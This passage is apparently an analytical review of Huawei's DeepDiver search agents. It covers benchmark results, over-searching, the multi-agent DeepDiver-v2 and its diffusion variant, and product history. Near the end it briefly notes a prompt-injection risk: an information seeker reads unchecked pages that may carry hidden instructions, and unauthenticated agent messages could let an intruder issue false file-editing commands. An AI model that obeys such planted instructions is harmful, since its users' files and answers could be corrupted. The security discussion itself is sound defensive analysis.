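| Pangu-7B, no search | 15.0 | 36.3 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Pangu-7B, with search | 20.4 (3.80) | 61.7 (1.87) | 30.9 (2.09) | 45.5 (2.41) |
| Pangu-7B after imitation | 30.3 (1.84) | 78.1 (1.37) | 38.4 (1.84) | 59.2 (1.49) |
| Pangu-7B, more imitation | 30.7 (1.77) | 80.0 (1.34) | 41.7 (1.83) | 53.5 (1.40) |
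| DeepDiver-Pangu-7B | 38.1 (2.89) | 83.7 (2.61) | 52.3 (3.05) | 69.5 (2.72) |
| DeepDiver-Qwen-7B | 37.6 (2.51) | 81.9 (1.90) | 44.5 (2.57) | 63.4 (2.07) |

Shi and colleagues call the two DeepDiver models "comparable" to DeepSeek-R1 on real-web tasks in the abstract of the final version. That is fair on WebPuzzle, where DeepDiver-Pangu-7B leads by one point, or about three questions, which is far too few to rank the models. But it trails DeepSeek-R1 by 13.5 points on FRAMES-zh and 9.8 on Bamboogle-zh. DeepSeek-R1 was also prompted to do the task without being trained for it, and newer models have long since overtaken it.

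The comparison with further imitation is more informative about the method. For the "more imitation" row, the team fine-tuned the same model on DeepSeek-R1's answers to the questions used for DeepDiver's reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning scored higher on all four tests, by 3.7 to 16 points.

A likely reason is that DeepSeek-R1, which has extensive knowledge and searches little, is a misleading example for a small model. One riddle describes a racing driver who set a record as Formula One's youngest points scorer, finished on the podium at the German Grand Prix for a midfield team, and later drove car number 26 in endurance races. The Qwen model that had only imitated DeepSeek-R1 proposed Nico Hülkenberg. Its own reasoning ruled him out because he had never finished on a podium, but it still gave him as the answer. DeepDiver also considered a wrong candidate, Chaz Mostert, but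 used only one query on him and three on other possibilities. One of those three queries led to Daniil Kvyat, the correct answer.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap on the Wikipedia-based sets to DeepSeek-R1's better memory. To test this, they ran DeepDiver and DeepSeek-R1 three times without search and removed the questions that the models could answer that way. With search switched on, DeepDiver beat DeepSeek-R1 on the remaining questions in every set, by 5.1 points on WebPuzzle.

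The DeepDiver paper describes the removed questions as "solvable by both models", but this can hardly be what the team did. DeepDiver-Qwen-7B, the version used for further analysis, is about 49 questions behind DeepSeek-R1 on FRAMES-zh. Removing questions that both models could answer from memory would close that gap only if DeepDiver got nearly all of them wrong once it could search. The team probably removed every question that either model could answer. Since DeepSeek-R1 answers 73% of Bamboogle-zh from memory, that would leave no more than about 19 of its 71 questions. The test is decent evidence that DeepDiver searches about as well as DeepSeek-R1 when neither knows the answer, though a user who just wants the right answer still benefits from the larger model's memory.

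### Does it search harder when a question is harder?

Shi and colleagues write that DeepDiver's search intensity is proportional to difficulty. DeepDiver-Qwen-7B averages 2.34 search rounds on the easy and medium WebPuzzle questions and 2.60 on the hard ones and outliers, an 11% increase. DeepSeek-R1, which had no training in SIS, goes from 1.30 to 1.58, a 22% increase. The comparison slightly favours DeepSeek-R1, because its failures define which questions count as hard. Even so, training seems to have increased searching on all questions much more than it taught the model to tell hard questions from easy ones.

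More searching doesn't guarantee better answers. Before training, Pangu-7B averaged 3.80 search rounds on WebPuzzle and scored 20.4%. DeepDiver-Pangu-7B scored nearly twice as high with 2.89 rounds. It must have learned to write better queries or make better use of the results, so the increase in rounds explains only part of the improvement.

DeepDiver-Qwen-7B beats DeepSeek-R1 27.9% to 24.2% on the hard questions and outliers, and Shi and colleagues treat this as evidence for SIS. But these are by definition the questions that DeepSeek-R1 mostly got wrong, so any other model would have an advantage on them. On the easy and medium questions, DeepSeek-R1 leads 61.1% to 55.6%.

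### Long answers and human searchers

The training questions all have short answers. To test whether the skill carries over to longer writing, the team used ProxyQA, which scores a text by whether it contains the answers to a list of hidden sub-questions. DeepDiver scored 32.7%, compared with 23.3% for the model trained only by imitation. DeepDiver also used more queries per question (10.5, compared with 7.4) and wrote texts more than three times as long.

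Length helps on a test of this kind because a longer text covers more sub-questions, and a false sentence lowers the score only if it affects one of them. DeepDiver's sample text about the world's hottest chilli is thorough but careless. It says Pepper X was bred in 2024, although the model's own notes date its Guinness certification to 2023. It also equates one milligram of capsaicin per kilogram with about 16 million units on the Scoville scale of spiciness, which is the value for pure capsaicin.

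Five people who hadn't worked on the test set also answered five WebPuzzle questions each. They got 44% right with about 6 queries per question, and DeepDiver got 40% with almost 11, a difference of one question out of 25. The table lists DeepSeek-R1 at 26.7% and the imitation model at 38.7%, but the text gives 38.7% as DeepSeek-R1's score. The text is probably right, since DeepSeek-R1 is clearly better on the full test, but the sample is so small that the discrepancy matters little.

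### The English comparison

Shi and colleagues also compared DeepDiver with R1-Searcher and DeepResearcher, two models that other teams had trained to search with reinforcement learning. Both trained on English questions based on Wikipedia, while DeepDiver trained entirely in Chinese. All three searched in English for this test. For fairness, Shi and colleagues used each project's grader and averaged the results. Each cell gives the scores of DeepDiver, R1-Searcher and DeepResearcher, in that order.

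| Grader | WebPuzzle in English | Bamboogle | FRAMES | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDiver's | 21.1 / 6.5 / 5.5 | 61.6 / 44.8 / 51.2 | 36.0 / 24.0 / 32.3 | 64.3 / 56.7 / 53.7 |
| R1-Searcher's | 16.0 / 13.5 / 15.5 | 43.2 / 46.4 / 51.6 | 22.4 / 24.3 / 32.8 | 44.0 / 54.7 / 54.8 |
| DeepResearcher's | 41.1 / 21.1 / 24.0 | 65.6 / 48.8 / 58.9 | 37.5 / 27.7 / 35.8 | 67.0 / 62.3 / 61.2 |
| Average | 26.1 / 13.7 / 15.0 | 56.8 / 46.7 / 53.9 | 32.0 / 25.3 / 33.6 | 58.4 / 57.9 / 56.6 |

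DeepDiver has the best average on every set except FRAMES. It also ranks first on every set with DeepResearcher's grader, so its lead isn't just a product of its own grader. But with R1-Searcher's grader, DeepDiver comes last on all three Wikipedia-based sets, by more than 10 points on HotpotQA. Its HotpotQA score ranges from 44% to 67% depending on the grader, while the other two models' scores vary by less than 8 points. Perhaps R1-Searcher's grader penalises something about the way DeepDiver writes its answers, but Shi and colleagues don't explain the difference. They show convincingly that DeepDiver's training carries over to another language, but not that DeepDiver beats the other two models on Wikipedia questions.

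### The cost of over-searching

DeepDiver used many more queries to get these results. It averaged 14.7 per question on the English WebPuzzle, against 7.5 for DeepResearcher and 1.9 for R1-Searcher. On HotpotQA it scored half a point higher than R1-Searcher but used 10.4 queries, compared with 2.3. Even on C-SimpleQA's simple questions, DeepDiver-Pangu-7B averaged 2.61 rounds of searching, against 1.17 for DeepSeek-R1, which scored slightly higher. Every query takes time and usually costs money, and the results fill up the 20,000 tokens that the model could handle in these experiments.

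Shi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare it to overthinking in reasoning models. It is unsurprising, because the reward gives the model no incentive to save queries. A correct answer after one query earns no more than one after seven rounds.

*SAAS* (2026) reports that simply penalising each search made training collapse. Instead, it first trains a model with 3 billion parameters to use search, then adds a reward that accounts for whether the model needs to search. Average searches fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0, while the F1 score dipped slightly and then held steady. Penalties for wasteful searches also seem to work. *DeepDive* (2025), a separate project from DeepDiver, penalises redundant queries, and *VideoSearcher* (2026), which trains agents to research questions about videos, penalises excessive and duplicate ones. Useful searches still became more frequent during VideoSearcher's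 training.

Searching less can improve accuracy. *Scaling Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning via Adaptive Information Control* describes a method that estimates how much more evidence would help before the model retrieves it. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method scored an average of 9.4 points higher across seven benchmarks than Search-R1, which learns only from whether its final answers are right.

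Too much searching can also do harm when a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found that search generally makes models more accurate on answerable questions but less willing to abstain on unanswerable ones. Over-searching was worse in reasoning models and in systems built for long research tasks. DeepDiver may be particularly prone to this because its team removed unsolvable questions from WebPuzzle, so the model had little chance to learn when to stop searching and say that it couldn't find an answer.

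Other researchers would need WebPuzzle to test this properly. In the preprint, Shi and colleagues promised to release it after a privacy and safety review, which is reasonable because some of the data comes from real users' queries. There is no sign of a public release as of late 2026. The *DeepDive* team has published its datasets, models and code.

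## From DeepDiver to Huawei's open models and products

Huawei has since published a successor to DeepDiver, called openPangu-Embedded-7B-DeepDiver, or DeepDiver-v2 for short. It belongs to openPangu, Huawei's brand for the Pangu models whose weights it publishes. The official repository is on GitCode, a Chinese code-sharing site, and also holds the technical report. The exact release date is unclear. *DLLM Agent* (Zhen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives 3 December 2025 as its access date for the report, so the report was online by then. A listing by Featherless, a company that hosts open models, gives the date 4 April 2026 (*openPangu-Embedded-7B-DeepDiver*, 2026), which must belong to a later copy.

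The model still has 7 billion parameters. The most visible change is that the software around it now divides the work among several agents.

### One question, three kinds of agent

Zhen and colleagues include the log of a run on this question: which technology company is named after an animal, belongs to a Chinese internet company, was formed from two merged in-house teams, and works on both software and hardware?

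A *planner* receives the question but has no search tool, so it writes a task for an *information seeker*. The task states the four conditions, what to return and how to judge the result. If no company fits, the seeker has to report the closest candidates and explain why they fail. The first DeepDiver had little practice at reporting that it had found no match.

The seeker can send several queries at once, open pages, download files and extract text from documents. It saves its findings in a file. In this run, the planner read the file and gave the answer as T-Head Semiconductor, Alibaba's chip company, whose Chinese name is a nickname for the honey badger. The run took 141 seconds.

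For a long report, the planner also gives a task to a *writer*, which sorts the saved search results, drafts the sections and combines them. According to openPangu's README, the writer can read files but can't search the web by default, so it can't look up the correct date if a seeker has recorded a wrong one.

Two of the tools, "think" and "reflect", run no code. When the model calls one, the software returns a fixed message that it can go on to use other tools. The useful part is the text the model writes as the tool's input, which serves the same purpose as ReAct's written thoughts. In Pangu-Agent's terms, both tools are intrinsic functions.

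The default limits are 40 steps for the planner, 30 for a seeker and 40 for the writer, whereas the first DeepDiver had at most seven rounds of search. Since the planner can send out several seekers, a run can exceed 100 steps, which is presumably the basis for the README's reference to questions of "100+ steps". According to the README, the system can also write reports of "3w+" words. The "w" stands for *wan*, Chinese for 10,000, and Featherless gives the figure as 30,000 characters.

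The download doesn't include a search engine. Users have to write the code that connects the system to a search service and a page reader, so two teams with the same model may well get different scores.

Other companies have settled on similar designs. *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from Tencent and two Chinese universities, describes a system in which a central orchestrator also hands subtasks to tools and specialised agents. This system puts more emphasis on managing the record of past steps, because irrelevant text builds up during long tasks and one early error can lead to others.

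### Scores on hard questions

The README lists scores of 18.3% on BrowseComp-zh, 8.3% on the English BrowseComp and 39.0% on XBench-DeepSearch. All three test the ability to find obscure facts online. The BrowseComp-zh questions were written backwards from known answers, and each combines several conditions so that the answer doesn't appear on the first page of search results.

These scores are low in absolute terms. DeepDiver-v2 gets more than four in five of the Chinese questions wrong, and eleven in twelve of the English ones. An open web agent from about the same time, trained from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 44.1% on BrowseComp-zh and 35.3% on BrowseComp. It has over four times as many parameters as DeepDiver-v2, so it needs more memory, but it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so it needs less computation per token. DeepDiver-v2's small size therefore explains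 only part of the gap. By 2026 the best proprietary models answered most of the BrowseComp questions correctly.

The README gives no results on these tests for the first DeepDiver or for DeepDiver-v2 working as a single agent, so it is hard to say how much the division of labour helped.

### A version that writes by denoising

In February 2026 Zhen and colleagues replaced the model inside DeepDiver-v2 with a *diffusion language model*, which starts with a stretch of masked tokens and fills them in over several passes. Ordinary language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they write one token at a time, from left to right, and can't go back. The name "diffusion" comes from image generators, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. In text, masked tokens take the place of the noise.

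openPangu-7B-Diffusion-DeepDiver does this in blocks, which are 32 tokens long in the paper's examples. On each pass, the model makes a guess for every masked token in the block and keeps the guesses in which its confidence exceeds 0.9. It then repeats the process with the remaining gaps. While it works on a block, it can take account of tokens on both sides of a gap. Once the block is full, the model moves on and can't change it. In one example, the first block settled which tool to call, and later blocks supplied the details, such as the web address.

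The training objective has two parts:

L = L_diffusion + 0.5 · L_autoregressive

The first measures how well the model restores masked tokens, and the second measures how well it predicts the next token in unmasked text, which helps it keep the skills of an ordinary model. Zhen and colleagues masked only the agent's next action and not the earlier conversation, because an agent in use always sees its full history. They also stopped the model from using connections between history and action that wouldn't exist in use. Leaving out either of these steps lowered accuracy from 15.5% to 14.5%, but that is a difference of one question on a 110-question test.

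openPangu's model card puts the training data at 11,000 records of agents at work. Autoregressive agents produced the original records, so the diffusion model learned by imitating a different kind of model. This stage used no reward, unlike the first DeepDiver's training.

For comparison, Zhen and colleagues fine-tuned the autoregressive openPangu-Embedded-7B on the same data and tested both models in the same software on 110 questions from BrowseComp-zh.

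| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Tool calls per question | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Turns per question | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Runs with a malformed tool call | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Calibration error | 59% | 66% |

The diffusion agent was also more than 30% faster from start to finish. Zhen and colleagues attribute this partly to better planning, which reduces the number of turns. But that number fell by only 12%, so most of the speedup must come from faster turns, presumably because the diffusion model can generate several tokens at once.

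Both agents were badly overconfident. Calibration error measures the gap between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. With 15.5% of answers correct and calibration errors of 59% and 66%, the agents were probably about 75% and 80% sure of their answers on average. This is a serious weakness in a research tool because users can't rely on the stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

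The limits on each run probably affected the results. Zhen and colleagues allowed 15 turns and 32,000 tokens, and the autoregressive agent averaged 14.8 turns, so it must have reached the turn limit on most questions. In an example about a folk-style song, they let the autoregressive agent continue, and it found the answer on turn 32, after more than an hour. The diffusion agent had identified the singer by turn 10, but then got stuck on faulty tool calls and never answered. Zhen and colleagues note that the autoregressive agent does better on indirectly worded questions like this one when it has more turns and a longer context.

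They also argue that the two kinds of model suit different questions. They give only percentages for each type, but together with the 17 correct answers per agent, these fit just one division of the 110 questions:

| Type of question | Questions | Autoregressive, correct | Diffusion, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain in which each fact leads to the next | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| Several independent conditions | 25 | 3 | 6 |
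| Scattered or conflicting evidence | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| Indirect wording | 30 | 4 | 3 |

Differences of two to four questions could easily be due to chance, though the pattern is plausible, since a model that processes a whole block at once may be better at keeping track of several conditions. The paper also found that the autoregressive agent had to correct 11 conflicts on average, compared with 2 for the diffusion agent. This difference could easily be due to chance too, because it covers only questions that both agents answered correctly, and the table implies there were at most 12 of those.

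The diffusion agent's speed advantage varies widely between examples. On the T-Head question, the autoregressive agent also found the right answer, but it wrote two plans, sent out six search tasks, three of which failed, and took over 19 minutes. For an investment report about Tesla, the diffusion agent took about 8 minutes and the autoregressive one 12. The advantage shrinks when most of the time goes into writing a long text.

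The models may also differ in more than how they generate text. The model card lists 700 billion tokens of continued training for the diffusion model, and the paper doesn't show that the comparison model had the same. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) is more pessimistic, finding diffusion models weak as agents wherever the task requires step-by-step planning or exact formatting. The malformed tool calls in Zhen and colleagues' tests support the point about formatting. Their training on agent records may explain why planning went better, but the diffusion model got half as many chain questions right as the comparison model, and those questions depend most on taking steps in order.

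### DeepDiver as a product

The first page of Shi and colleagues' preprint carries the branding of Huawei Cloud's Pangu models. Huawei Cloud presented DeepDiver three weeks later, at its developer conference in June 2025, as part of Pangu 5.5, the new version of its commercial model family. The company claimed that DeepDiver could take a question requiring more than ten steps and answer it in five minutes, and that it could write reports of over 10,000 words.

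Neither claim is about accuracy. An agent can take ten steps in five minutes and still reach a wrong answer. Huawei Cloud also didn't tie the claims to a public set of questions. The research papers do measure how often the answer is right, mostly on questions with short answers. They don't contradict the claim about speed, but they suggest that speed depends heavily on the question and the model. On the later DeepDiver-v2, the T-Head question took from two to 19 minutes.

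### Larger models for longer tasks

In 2026 Huawei moved to much larger models and made agents a main purpose of the openPangu family. It had already published tool-use scores for openPangu-R-72B-2512, a model with 74 billion parameters. On Tau2-Bench's simulated customer-service tasks, Huawei reported scores of 78.7% for a shop, 65.3% for an airline and 49.4% for a telecoms company. Longer reasoning raised the shop and airline scores by about 7 points each but made almost no difference in telecoms.

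Huawei announced openPangu-2.0 on 12 June 2026 at a conference for developers who work with its operating system, HarmonyOS. The smaller version, Flash, came first, and Pro followed on 31 July. Pro has 505 billion parameters and uses 18 billion of them for each token, according to *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 智东西. Huawei trained Pro on its own Ascend AI processors.

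The design suits an agent whose record keeps growing. Pro can handle a context of 512,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 in the first DeepDiver's experiments. To limit the computation this requires, two of every three layers attend only to nearby text, while the third selects relevant passages from the entire record. The model also predicts three extra tokens at a time to generate text faster.

Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, has said he wants to make Pangu the world's best model. 智东西 points out that the technical report does not compare Pro with other companies' models, and that Pro still trails the leading models on complex software engineering.

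In September, Huawei's Ascend Tribe released the code for openPangu-2.0's pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). The group's GitCode account also hosts DeepDiver-v2. The code is probably more useful to outside researchers than another set of benchmark scores, because they can now see how Huawei trains its models with rewards.

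On 15 November, openPangu-2.1-Pro became available on Huawei Cloud. 每日经济新闻's *开源盘古模型openPangu-2.1-Pro正式上线华为云* (2026), a short item in a Chinese business newspaper, lists deep research and control of HarmonyOS among the improvements. 中华网's *开源盘古新模型上线华为云 鸿蒙系统操控更强了* (2026) adds that Huawei used more than 100,000 specialised pieces of data to teach the model when to call a tool and which to choose. The model already works with AgentArts, Huawei Cloud's platform for building agents, and with Huawei Cloud's coding and office products. Neither article gives a score for deep research, so the size of that improvement is unknown.

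Huawei Cloud was reported in autumn 2026 to be ending sales of Pangu. This can't have applied to every Pangu model on the service, given the November launch, which EconoTimes' *Huawei Cloud Adds openPangu-2.1-Pro to Its MaaS Platform* (2026) also reported. The earlier reports may have concerned particular older services.

No public document seems to connect the new model's "deep research" to DeepDiver's training. The announcements mention neither DeepDiver nor search intensity scaling, and the term "deep research" is now common across the industry. Huawei may have reused the data or the reward design, or it may equally have started again, since a model of this size has different weaknesses from one with 7 billion parameters.

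### What became of Pangu-Agent

Pangu-Agent's link to a product is weaker still. There is no public evidence that its code went into AgentArts or HarmonyOS. Huawei has, however, moved in the direction that Christianos and colleagues hoped for. Shenzhen Government Online reports that the AI features of HarmonyOS now run entirely on an agent-based architecture, with the voice assistant Xiaoyi at the centre. Some Pangu-Agent researchers later worked on phone agents, which makes some influence possible but doesn't establish it.

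The researchers themselves were in contact by mid-2025, after both groups had finished their first papers. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, appeared that June, about three weeks after the DeepDiver preprint. Its thirteen authors include Xiaoguang Li and Lifeng Shang from DeepDiver, and Jianye Hao, Kun Shao and Jun Wang from Pangu-Agent. Li also co-wrote *DLLM Agent* with a Jun Wang at University College London, very probably the Jun Wang from Pangu-Agent.

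### Licences, warnings and safety tests

Huawei releases both versions of DeepDiver-v2 under its own openPangu licence, which it describes as permissive. In the accompanying notices, it disclaims responsibility for errors and tells users not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice in fields such as medicine and law.

Huawei also warns in the DeepDiver-v2 README that messages between the system's components have no built-in encryption or authentication, and leaves it to users to add both. By default, the tool server accepts connections only from the same machine, which limits the danger. But if a company spreads the components over several machines without further protection, an intruder on its network could read the agents' messages or send the tool server false commands. Because the tools can write and edit files, those commands could alter files as well as cause wrong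 answers.

Encryption wouldn't protect an agent from hidden instructions in a hostile web page, and an information seeker reads many pages that nobody has checked. The README warns about the privacy and accuracy of outside search services but doesn't mention this risk.

Published safety tests are scarce. The model card for openPangu-R-72B-2512 lists more than twenty benchmarks for knowledge, mathematics, programming and tool use. The closest to a safety test measures how often the model makes things up when it summarises a text. Neither the card nor the public notes for the two DeepDiver-v2 models include results for harmful requests or misuse of tools.
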